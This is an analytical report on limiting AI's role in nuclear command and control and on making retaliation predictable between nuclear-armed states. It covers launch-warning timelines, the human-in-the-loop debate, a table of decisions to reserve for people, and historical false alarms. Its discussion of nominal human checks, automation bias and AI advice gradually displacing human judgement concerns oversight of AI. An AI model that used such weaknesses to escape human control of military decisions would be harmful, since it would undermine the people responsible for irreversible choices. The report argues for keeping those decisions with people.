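# Limiting AI in key military decisions and making retaliation predictable between nuclear-armed states

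## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and the chain of command

Nuclear deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by making sure that any attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence for warning, planning and intelligence, two proposals aim to keep it from upsetting the balance between these states. One reserves certain military decisions for people, and the other has states decide and announce in advance how they would respond proportionately to an attack. Both draw on Cold War ideas about why nuclear-armed rivals refrain from attacking each other, and both depend on how warnings reach leaders and how orders reach missile crews.

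### Deterrence and the second strike

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker believes that the ability to retaliate would survive the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) accordingly bases deterrence on a credible guarantee that nuclear forces can strike under any circumstances. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and states get it mainly by making some of their weapons hard to find. Acton (2013) points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every nuclear-armed state has missile submarines, road-mobile missiles, or both.

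A state has more reason to fire its nuclear weapons first if few of them would survive an enemy strike. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* gives a formula that American planners use to calculate the probability that a weapon arrives on target. It multiplies the weapon's reliability by the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch and the probability that it gets through the enemy's defences. Suppose a state has 100 warheads, each 90% reliable and 80% likely to get through. If the state fires first, 72 arrive. If it waits and is attacked, about 65 arrive if 90% of the warheads survive, but only about 7 arrive if 10% survive. The prospect of losing that much of its force gives the state a reason to fire early, even if it never wanted a war.

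Strategists have never agreed on how much of a nuclear arsenal must be able to survive an attack to deter one. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the nuclear balance was delicate and hard to maintain, while others thought a few survivable weapons would be enough because each could cause so much destruction.

### What strategic stability means

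Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, means that nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that the fear of being attacked could create pressure to attack. Each side worries that the other is about to fire and knows that the other has the same worry, which can lead two states to war even when both would prefer peace.

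Officials and scholars also use "strategic stability" more loosely. Acton cites three usages from the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build more of them (arms race stability). A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations generally. Acton prefers a definition narrower than all three, in which a relationship is stable if neither party sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition covers a hasty launch, a dispersal of bombers over a few hours and a missile programme lasting years, because all three can be responses to the same feeling of vulnerability.

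A roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* in spring 2026 revisited strategic stability in light of new technology. Its introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), stays close to the narrow sense of the term, in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that war is still possible under stable conditions, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Some theorists expect more fighting at lower levels when the nuclear balance is stable, because neither side fears that a border clash will end in nuclear war. They call this the stability-instability paradox.

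Gavin, the sceptic of the group, argues that Schelling and his colleagues misread the two cases that frightened them most, the slide into war in July 1914 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Historians now mostly see the first as the result of deliberate political decisions, and American leaders knew before the second that their demands on Japan made war very likely. Gavin concludes that weapons and alert levels rarely cause wars. Acton had largely accepted this point in 2013, when he wrote that politics brings states to the brink, but that once they are there it matters a great deal whether either of them feels forced to shoot first. The narrow concept of strategic stability is therefore still useful as a test of one danger among several. Greitens (2026) argues in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* that the theory is also limited because it was developed around two superpowers,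 and its assumptions fit nine nuclear powers poorly.

### Why a sudden shift in power is dangerous

Schelling's argument concerns a crisis of hours or days, but similar reasoning applies over months and years when a state expects its position to change. For example, one of two rivals might begin to field sensors that can find the other's submarines. The side falling behind could still retaliate at first, but perhaps not two years later. If it lost that ability, it would have to accept whatever its rival demanded. The rival may promise restraint, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

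Suppose a war now would do harm W to a state, being attacked later with no means of reply would do harm D, and the later attack has probability q. Striking early looks better than waiting when W is less than q times D. If D is 100 and W is 60, the state prefers to strike once it thinks the later attack is more than 60% likely. But if the rival has a secure second strike, a war now would also do harm of about 100, and no probability makes striking worthwhile. A secure second strike on both sides therefore removes most of the reason to attack early, and a technology that threatens second-strike forces restores it.

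The side that is briefly ahead also has a reason to act quickly, because its advantage shrinks once the rival hides its weapons better, builds more of them or copies the new technology. If its leaders expect a confrontation sooner or later, they would rather have it while W is low for them. The risk that the rival may lash out from desperation gives them another reason to go first. A short lead can therefore be more dangerous than a lasting one, because the side that holds it has limited time to use it.

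The clearest case of both pressures in the literature began during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, and it did not end in a first strike. The United States was well ahead in long-range nuclear forces and examined a plan for attacking the Soviet Union first. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned of this in early 1962. According to Acton, this helped prompt him to put missiles in Cuba, where they could make up for the long-range weapons he lacked. Acton thinks that a frightened state is in general more likely to take such a step, or to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike, which few states could carry out anyway. Inequality also does not always produce a crisis. Gavin notes that the superpowers reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when American superiority was overwhelming, and that their relations worsened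 in the 1970s, after treaties had formalized rough equality.

### The five functions of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communication links used to warn, command and restrain nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off without that order, two requirements that are in tension.

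The Department of Defense divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which the retired American general Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using those forces, which involves choosing targets, matching weapons to them and calculating the expected damage. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about a state's own forces, possible targets and events abroad, and includes detecting missile launches. Decision-making is the review and consultation that leads to a choice about nuclear use, which in the United States only the president can authorise. Force direction turns that choice into orders, including orders to stop an operation or disable weapons.

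Only one of the five contains the decision to launch, but the others shape it. Peacetime planners determine which options a president will see, and analysts at warning centres determine whether the president is woken. A rule that only keeps AI out of the final order still allows it in all of this earlier work.

### One warning, minute by minute

Land-based missiles launched from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), and missiles from a submarine near the coast might take half that.

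About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Warning staff then look for a second source that works on a different physical principle, usually radar, which can detect the missiles only once they rise above its horizon. They compare the two with other intelligence and confirm the readings by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command judges whether an attack is under way, and the assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line.

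By then much of the half hour has gone. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, gives 12 minutes at most. The launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. Land-based missiles also have to clear their silos before the incoming warheads land. A 1975 study published by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that they would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the warheads land at minute 30, the president therefore has to decide by about minute 23. In a submarine attack with a 15-minute flight, the deadline is about minute 8, and detection and assessment must fit into the same eight minutes. Once the order has gone out,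 the president cannot cancel it, even after learning that the alarm was false.

Launch on warning means giving the order inside this window, before any warhead has landed. Riding out an attack means letting minute 30 pass and retaliating only after the effects have confirmed what happened. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. American officials call the first option "launch under attack", and Trinkunas and Lin use the same phrase for the second.)

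The case for launching on warning is that an attack could destroy silo-based missiles, whose locations are known, along with the means of ordering a reply. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, then in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles, described firing on warning as the best military answer to a strike by Soviet submarines. Officials in the Carter administration disagreed. They wrote that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

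A state that rides out an attack may lose its silos, its capital and its leader, so it needs submarines that survive and communications that can still reach them. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this purpose, and one type can launch land-based missiles itself. After impact, the state knows that the attack was real, roughly how large it was and what it hit. A leader who wants to retaliate in proportion needs this information, and one who launches on warning has only an estimate made before impact.

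American policy allows a president to launch nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands or to wait until afterward. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can withstand a first attack and that presidents need not rely on launching early. Trinkunas and Lin attribute the pressure to decide quickly largely to missiles in fixed silos, and suggest that a country relying only on submarines and aircraft could wait.

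### People in the loop, and three kinds of automation

Debates about machines in this chain centre on a person's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. If a computer has prepared a launch order at minute 15, the order waits until the president approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The same order goes out at minute 20 unless the president cancels it, so a broken telephone line is enough to start a war. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody has a chance to intervene.

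Terms such as "in the loop" describe single steps, not whole systems. A president may be in the loop for a launch even though unsupervised software has already decided which sensor readings to pass on. The United States tried to address this in 2022 by committing to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning and advice that come before an order.

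Automation in nuclear forces is much older than the current interest in AI, and Horowitz dates it to the 1960s. In the American system, a person had to activate the emergency message that orders a launch, and machines then delivered it to commanders in the field. A more extreme example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch authority if the military lost contact with the leadership. Software of this generation follows if-then rules that programmers wrote. It can fail badly, but an engineer can usually find the rule that failed.

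A machine learning model instead finds patterns in training data and applies them to new cases, often with a confidence score. Horowitz observes that a model for recognising missile attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Nobody can be sure how it would classify an event that the simulations left out, and it may not provide an explanation that a duty officer could check in two minutes.

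Language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They generate text themselves, so they can summarise intelligence reports or draft a list of options. Shanahan thinks they pose a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests. An analyst with no nuclear duties might use one to prepare an assessment, which colleagues then build on and which reaches a nuclear planner with nothing to indicate that a machine wrote part of it. Shanahan also judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for such work. That objection will weaken as models improve, but the lack of labelling will still be a problem.

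Governments have so far been slow to bring AI into NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, although he quotes the head of US Strategic Command promising to use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI was entering the cybersecurity of American NC3, but that nuclear uses had lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Few people in the field want a complete ban on AI in NC3. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire expects large benefits for early warning and says that "no AI in NC3" garbles what he and his colleagues recommended, which was to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

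### The two proposals

The first proposal would reserve decisions beyond some point in this chain for people. Its supporters have to specify which decisions those are, and how much time and independent information a person needs to make a real decision. The second proposal addresses the rival's fears by having a state name the kind or level of attack that would trigger a response (the threshold) and tie the size of the response to the size of the attack by a known rule (graded retaliation). A rival that knows the rule has less reason to gamble on a weak response or to fear that a small clash will bring an all-out strike.

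A retaliation policy can be predictable without being automatic. It is predictable if a rival can work out, before attacking, roughly what the response will be, and automatic if a machine carries out the response once its conditions are met, with no further human decision. For example, a government could announce that it would answer the destruction of one air base by destroying one comparable base, but still leave the order to a president who first establishes that the attack was real and who carried it out. A secret machine programmed to fire would be automatic but unpredictable to rivals.

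A rival may doubt that a president would carry out a published threat to retaliate. Automating the retaliation removes that doubt, but it also removes the pause in which somebody might notice that the attack never happened or that a third country was behind it. Horowitz thinks most leaders will not hand this decision to a machine because they want to remain free to choose. The same wish could make them reluctant to publish a rule at all.

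## Which military decisions to reserve for people

AI could contribute to every decision people make between a sensor's first reading and the end of a nuclear war. Almost nobody wants a machine to give the launch order, but people disagree about the steps before it, where software already does some of the work, and about decisions in conventional war that could lead to a nuclear one.

### Detecting a launch and judging whether it is an attack

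People object least to using AI in detection. Warning software has to separate a missile's exhaust from reflected sunlight, space debris and noise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) says American satellites were recognising the infrared signatures of missiles automatically by the 1970s. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, and other software could flag a sensor whose readings suggest a fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a workshop counted early warning among the lower-risk uses of AI, at least with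 older, rule-based software.

A real launch may still be a test, a space launch or an attack on somebody else. To tell which, warning staff need to know what is happening in the world as well as what the sensors show. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and set off a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI system responsible for integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Staff can telephone the radar stations and find out that the radars have detected nothing, which a model that reads only the computer's feed cannot do.

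Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack, while a real attack comes once in a thousand years and is always detected. Over a thousand years, the system raises 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm on its own is about 1% likely to be real. In a severe crisis the probability would be much higher, but how much higher depends on what the rival's leaders intend, and infrared sensors can't measure that.

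An alarm is much more likely to be real if the separate radar check confirms it. If radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, only one confirmed false alarm remains in the thousand years, and a confirmed alarm is about 50% likely to be real. This holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If a single AI model merges both feeds before anyone sees them, one fault in the model can corrupt both. AI can therefore clean up each sensor's data at little risk, but staff need to keep separate access to the satellite and the radar.

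Experts disagree about whether AI should inform a president's nuclear decisions. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro wanted AI to classify launches and work out flight paths, so that the president would have more time to think. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, objected to AI in anything that feeds into the decision. He especially opposed a system that predicts surprise attacks, arguing that nobody has the data to build one.

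### Options, advice and the launch order

US Strategic Command can adapt its prepared nuclear options as a crisis unfolds, but Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, believes the options are still quite limited. Ford, a former senior American arms control official, points out that a president who wanted to spare some targets and add others could hardly get a new plan in a few minutes. AI might supply one, along with an estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

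Such a plan would be only as good as the intelligence behind it. Agahi illustrates the danger with a conventional war, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. US forces used AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify targets, and a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Lin would rather have AI help to choose targets in advance, when people have time to check the list, than have it choose them on the spot. Participants in the Federation's workshop put planning and targeting in general among the higher-risk uses, though they too worried less about output that people could validate without time pressure. People have to check the plan in peacetime, because a mistake they miss then can stay in it for years.

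A system that recommends an option, rather than only listing the options, needs a measure of what makes one better. It might count expected deaths or surviving enemy missiles, but neither measure predicts whether the opponent will stop fighting, and there are no past nuclear exchanges to learn that from. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would formally be in the loop, but all of the leader's information would have come through the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the leader less likely to refuse.

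Software meant only to list options can also end up recommending some by accident. If it shows a president only three of a hundred possible plans, it has already made most of the decision. Hays suggests screens that show the trade-offs between courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no prompt. Letting planners see which options the software left out, and why, would also help.

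Nearly all writers say that only people should authorise nuclear use. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer do so, although the Federation notes that some analysts have pushed for delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems. Even with this much agreement, the wording of a rule matters. Mineiro's exception, as she put it in the debate, was for automated release "with humans not on the loop". Read literally, this would permit a system that launches unless somebody stops it. She probably meant something stricter, since she also said that the use of nuclear weapons must remain a human judgement, but a treaty or regulation would have to make this explicit.

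### Sending the order and stopping the war

Once the president has decided, Pentagon staff turn the decision into a short coded message and send it by several routes, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Two people must independently confirm the order before anyone can act on it. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks called permissive action links, which open only with the right code.

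AI could help here by steering messages around jammed or damaged links faster than an operator could. It could also strengthen control over who gets near the weapons. Lin suggests using it to flag worrying information about staff for human review and to recognise authorised people by features such as their gait. Hays rates automatic routing as a medium risk. The software may cut a key official out of the conversation and so shift authority to somebody else without anyone having decided it. Hays also points out that designers deliberately made the locks slow to leave time for a last human check. Software that optimises for speed would cut that delay. People should therefore authenticate the order and turn the keys, while AI routes the messages.

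After the first strikes, leaders would need to know which of their forces survive, what the enemy still has and whether it is willing to stop. Hays sees a use for AI in analyzing satellite, radar and signals data to assess the damage. But a false report that the country's submarines have been destroyed could persuade a president to fire all its remaining weapons.

Ford makes a case for full autonomy in damage limitation, the attempt during an all-out nuclear war to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before it can fire them. He regards this as a largely mechanical problem of finding and hitting targets quickly, in which psychology and bargaining matter much less. He compares it to a warship's close-in gun, which the crew can switch to automatic when several missiles are approaching in open sea.

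The comparison is weak because the ship's gun destroys incoming missiles, while damage limitation sends more nuclear weapons into the enemy's territory. Both states might still have cities to save and a reason to agree to a ceasefire. To arrange one, each would need a living leader on the other side who can reach the remaining forces, and a system attacking launchers and command posts at full speed might kill that leader. It would also be impossible to be sure early on that the war had become all-out. People should therefore decide whether to continue or stop for as long as any of them can communicate.

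### Decisions outside the nuclear chain

Ford worries more about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command. In a war between two nuclear-armed states, each side would have to win battles while keeping the other from concluding that a nuclear attack had begun. These aims conflict over some targets. Destroying a command post may help on the battlefield but also cut the enemy off from its nuclear forces. A missile battery may carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Software that chooses targets for their military value alone would rank both highly, and an enemy that lost them might decide to use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

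Satellites pose the same problem. Hays cites a network of American communications satellites certified to carry nuclear orders but used mainly for conventional messages. Lin describes an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the victim may mistake the attack for preparation for a first strike, even though neither side has put AI in its nuclear command system.

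Current American rules are looser for conventional attacks than for the use of nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear weapons but only of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force in general. A conventional attack on a dual-use satellite would fall under the weaker standard. The gap matters because AI is being adopted first in conventional operations, such as the Iran campaign.

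Some operations deliberately target nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a growing role for AI in "left of launch" operations, which try to predict an opponent's missile launch and prevent it by disabling what the launch depends on. The idea of attacking nuclear command links dates back at least to 1982–83, when, Ford recounts, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit to explore, among other things, jamming Soviet military communications and injecting false signals into them. AI could make such attacks easier. It could also falsely predict a launch, and acting on that prediction would give the opponent a reason to fire.

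Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. States have considered it because an attack might kill leaders before they could give an order. British prime ministers, for instance, write letters telling missile submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. Under this arrangement, a person still reads the instructions and judges whether the condition holds. AI would change this if software determined whether the government had ceased to exist. From a distance, a power cut or a cyberattack can look much like the destruction of a government. A leader should therefore decide personally what authority to give and to whom, and the officer who receives it should confirm by several means that the condition holds.

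Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms removes a different safeguard, a crew who could notice that the vehicle was off course or had a faulty arming system. A ballistic missile has no crew either, but it flies for only about half an hour, after somebody has ordered an attack. An uncrewed submarine or aircraft could carry a warhead on patrol for much longer before any order to attack. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, is the leading example. Contact with a vehicle deep under water is slow and unreliable, so a mistaken order could be hard to cancel.

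The American B-21 bomber, by contrast, flies with a crew, although the US Air Force at first wanted the option of flying it without one. A bomber crew can turn back if the order changes. Uncrewed aircraft that escort a nuclear bomber but carry no nuclear weapons are a lesser concern. Saalman lists the AI-piloted Valkyrie among the American systems that could work alongside nuclear platforms. The decision to reserve for people is therefore whether to put a nuclear warhead on an uncrewed vehicle at all. Refusing is the simplest course, because a promise to keep a person in the loop can be kept only while the radio link works.

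The decision to launch a large cyber or drone counterattack is a less obvious one to reserve for people, because it involves no nuclear weapons and speed matters in both cyber and drone fighting. Ford warns that a state could mistake a malfunction for an attack on its nuclear command. An attacker might also route an operation through a third country to put the blame there. Software can block hostile traffic or shoot down approaching drones with limited consequences, but striking back at the opponent's networks or drone bases widens the war, perhaps against the wrong state. Using machines may also make leaders bolder. Ford gives the example of an uncrewed submersible sent to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which both sides might treat as less serious than a clash between crewed ships, at least until the exchanges built up.

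### Five tests for reserving a decision

These cases share features that can serve as tests. The most important test is whether anyone can undo the act. A crew cannot recall a launched missile, but an engineer can restore a network connection that software blocked by mistake. The next most important is how likely the opponent is to escalate in response, which depends on both the damage the act does and what it appears to mean.

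Another test is whether real data exist to train and check the system. Scharre contrasted nuclear war with driving, where companies could test their cars on the roads they would later use and learn from accidents. The system's exposure to deception also matters, because an opponent can feed false signals to sensors or corrupt training data in a way that shows only in a crisis.

The last test, the time available, needs more care, because people cite a shortage of time both for and against automation. A shortage of time is a reason to use a machine only when delay would do more harm than an error. If a ship's crew waits too long to fire at an incoming missile, the missile hits the ship, whereas a mistaken shot may waste only ammunition. But automated or semi-automated defences have also killed people, as when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

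The balance is very different for nuclear retaliation. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would do 10,000 times as much harm as losing the silo missiles in a real attack. Launching without a further check makes sense only if the alarm has less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being false. To show with 95% confidence that a system's alarms are that reliable, testers would need to see about 30,000 alarms in a row without a false one. Only simulations could produce that many, and running them would not show whether they are realistic.

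Lin proposes similar criteria for lower-risk uses, including low stakes, time for review, a clear right answer and the ability to carry on if the AI fails. He thinks no common scale can combine them, and advises policymakers to look at how many a use meets. Counting would be too lenient for a few decisions, because good data and plenty of time do not make a mistaken nuclear launch acceptable. A safer rule is to reserve for people any act that is irreversible or likely to cause serious escalation, and to use the other criteria to settle how much AI may help the person who decides. The table applies this rule.

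| Decision | Permitted role for AI | What people keep | Tests that weigh most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Filter noise, track objects, flag faulty sensors | Separate access to each sensor's data | Deception |
| Judging whether it is an attack | Compare signals and point out conflicts | The judgement itself | Training data, deception |
| Drawing up options | Calculate routes and damage, draft plans for review | Aims, limits and approval of each plan | Time for review |
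| Recommending an option | Show consequences and trade-offs, with no single ranking | The advice to the leader | Training data, escalation |
| Authorising nuclear use | None | The whole decision | Irreversibility |
| Transmitting and executing the order | Keep links working, detect forged messages | Authentication, arming and launch | Irreversibility, deception |
| Ending the exchange | Assess damage, restore communications | Every decision to continue, pause or stop | Escalation, deception |
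| Striking warning satellites, command links or nuclear forces | Warn that a target has a nuclear role | Approval of each attack by political leaders | Escalation |
| Predelegating authority | None in granting it or in finding that its conditions hold | The grant, and confirmation of the conditions | Irreversibility, deception |
| Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Navigation and maintenance of unarmed vehicles | The decision to arm a vehicle, preferably a refusal | Irreversibility |
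| Starting a large cyber or drone counterattack | Block, isolate and intercept | Any strike on the opponent's territory or networks | Escalation, deception |

### How much help to accept

Few people in this debate would agree with every row of the table. Mineiro would allow AI for almost everything short of releasing weapons. She notes that engineers already use it to design the chips in nuclear command systems and to process signals from warning sensors, so a general ban would remove tools that work. Her main argument is that faster analysis could give a president more time to make a grave decision. For example, adding two minutes to a ten-minute window would give the president a fifth more time.

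Scharre replied that the extra minutes come with added uncertainty if a leader does not know whether to trust the algorithm. The Federation's workshop raised two further doubts: faster analysis may simply speed up everyone's decisions, and governments can create time in other ways, including by changing doctrine. A state prepared to ride out an attack gains far more time than software could save, so Mineiro's case is strongest for a state that plans to launch on warning. She also conceded in the debate that AI becomes less suitable as a decision about retaliation approaches, and that officials could not always trace who was responsible for an AI-generated input.

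Scharre's position also has weak points. In January 2025 he argued that AI systems cope badly with anything outside their training data, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems. But there are still no real attacks to test them on, and opponents still have an interest in fooling them. Scharre also accepted AI for identifying mobile missile launchers in images, a task with a clear right answer. This use passes his test of reliability, but a rival may fear it more as it becomes more effective.

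Ford argues that even a flawed AI tool might lead to a more careful decision than the present system allows, because a president in a warning crisis will have neither days to think nor a large team of advisers. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal group of experts. But a plan that software produces in seconds still needs checking, and the president won't have time to do that either. Ford himself cites reports that overwhelmed operators in conventional wars approved machine-generated targets almost automatically. His idea works better if planners use AI before a crisis to prepare and review many more variations of plans, which a president could then search quickly.

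Lin would judge each use of AI separately. He sees little danger in using it to predict when a missile part will fail, and much more in using it to recommend a course of action. But systems that pass their own reviews may still fail in combination. If an assessment goes through ten steps, each right 99% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, it will be right only about 90% of the time. The result may be worse if several steps rely on the same model, because they can repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

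For this reason, Shanahan would extend scrutiny well beyond nuclear command to the intelligence and conventional systems that feed it. He wants studies of how AI in one system could influence another, and bans where the combined effects are too dangerous. He is particularly worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because it is harder to enforce limits on them than to assign them a task. Very strict limits on AI in warning and planning could also exclude software that spots a broken sensor before it causes a false alarm, so it makes more sense to limit what AI may conclude at those stages than to keep it out of them.

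Someone also has to apply these limits when the armed forces buy a new system. The Federation's workshop found no agreed American guidance for assessing proposals to add AI to nuclear command, and no measures for comparing them with simpler changes. It also noted that much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, which gives the United States time to write that guidance before the replacements arrive.

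## What makes a human check on AI effective

A person can have the last word on a decision and still have almost no influence over it. Suppose software picks 20 of 5,000 sensor readings to show a duty officer, who has 15 seconds to choose between only two answers, "confirm" and "reject". The officer cannot see the other 4,980 readings or telephone a radar station, and nothing on the screen gives a reason to reject. The officer formally makes the decision but will confirm nearly everything, so anyone who knew the software could predict the outcome without knowing who was on duty.

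AI can come to advise presidents on nuclear decisions through small steps, without anyone planning it. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, describes how in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Later the software might infer from a president's searches what he or she wants to know, and eventually recommend courses of action with their pros and cons, as human advisers do. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

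Time pressure makes the problem worse. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much once events move so fast that leaders need AI to keep up. Three cases from before modern AI show what people need to overrule a machine, and what happens when they lack it.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

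The US Air Force's new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later it set off a level-five alarm, the highest level at the time, at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty.

The radar had detected the rising moon. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and an echo from the edge of this radar's range took about 0.03 seconds. Echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds, as Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains, but on the screens they looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. The equipment was working properly, but its designers had not considered that it might detect the moon.

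Staff in Colorado had other information. The computer was supposed to calculate where incoming warheads would land, and according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, they treated the alarm as false because it produced no such predictions. The object also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, which is much too slow for a missile. According to a press article in the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States that day hard to believe.

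Accounts differ on how calmly people reacted. Ray describes a routine dismissal, while Time reports a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers waiting on runways. At the time, Thule lacked a second type of radar that the original plan had included to track suspicious objects and reduce false alarms. The Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money. Its construction began that same month and finished in July 1961.

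### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the satellites' designers had tried to prevent false alarms by having the satellites watch the edge of the Earth at a glancing angle. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and sunlit clouds would seldom trigger an alarm. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. The system had entered service only the previous year, and this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

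Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as an attack. Procedure required him to report it to his superiors, according to a summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando on RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster. Petrov relied mainly on his briefings. He had been told many times that an American attack would be massive, Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* recounts, and five missiles could do little damage. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection became stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passed.

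The software had matched points of light to the pattern of a launch, but it had no information about how the United States would probably start a war. Petrov had that knowledge, and it helped partly because the false alarm happened to be small. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles.

The American false alarm of November 1979 did look like a large attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. An aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other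 warning systems had detected no launches. Judging the alarm by the number of missiles, as Petrov did in 1983, would have suggested that the attack was real, and only the independent sensors showed that it was not.

### The British Tornado, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as a hostile missile that homes in on radars, and a separate system for identifying friendly aircraft did not correct the error.

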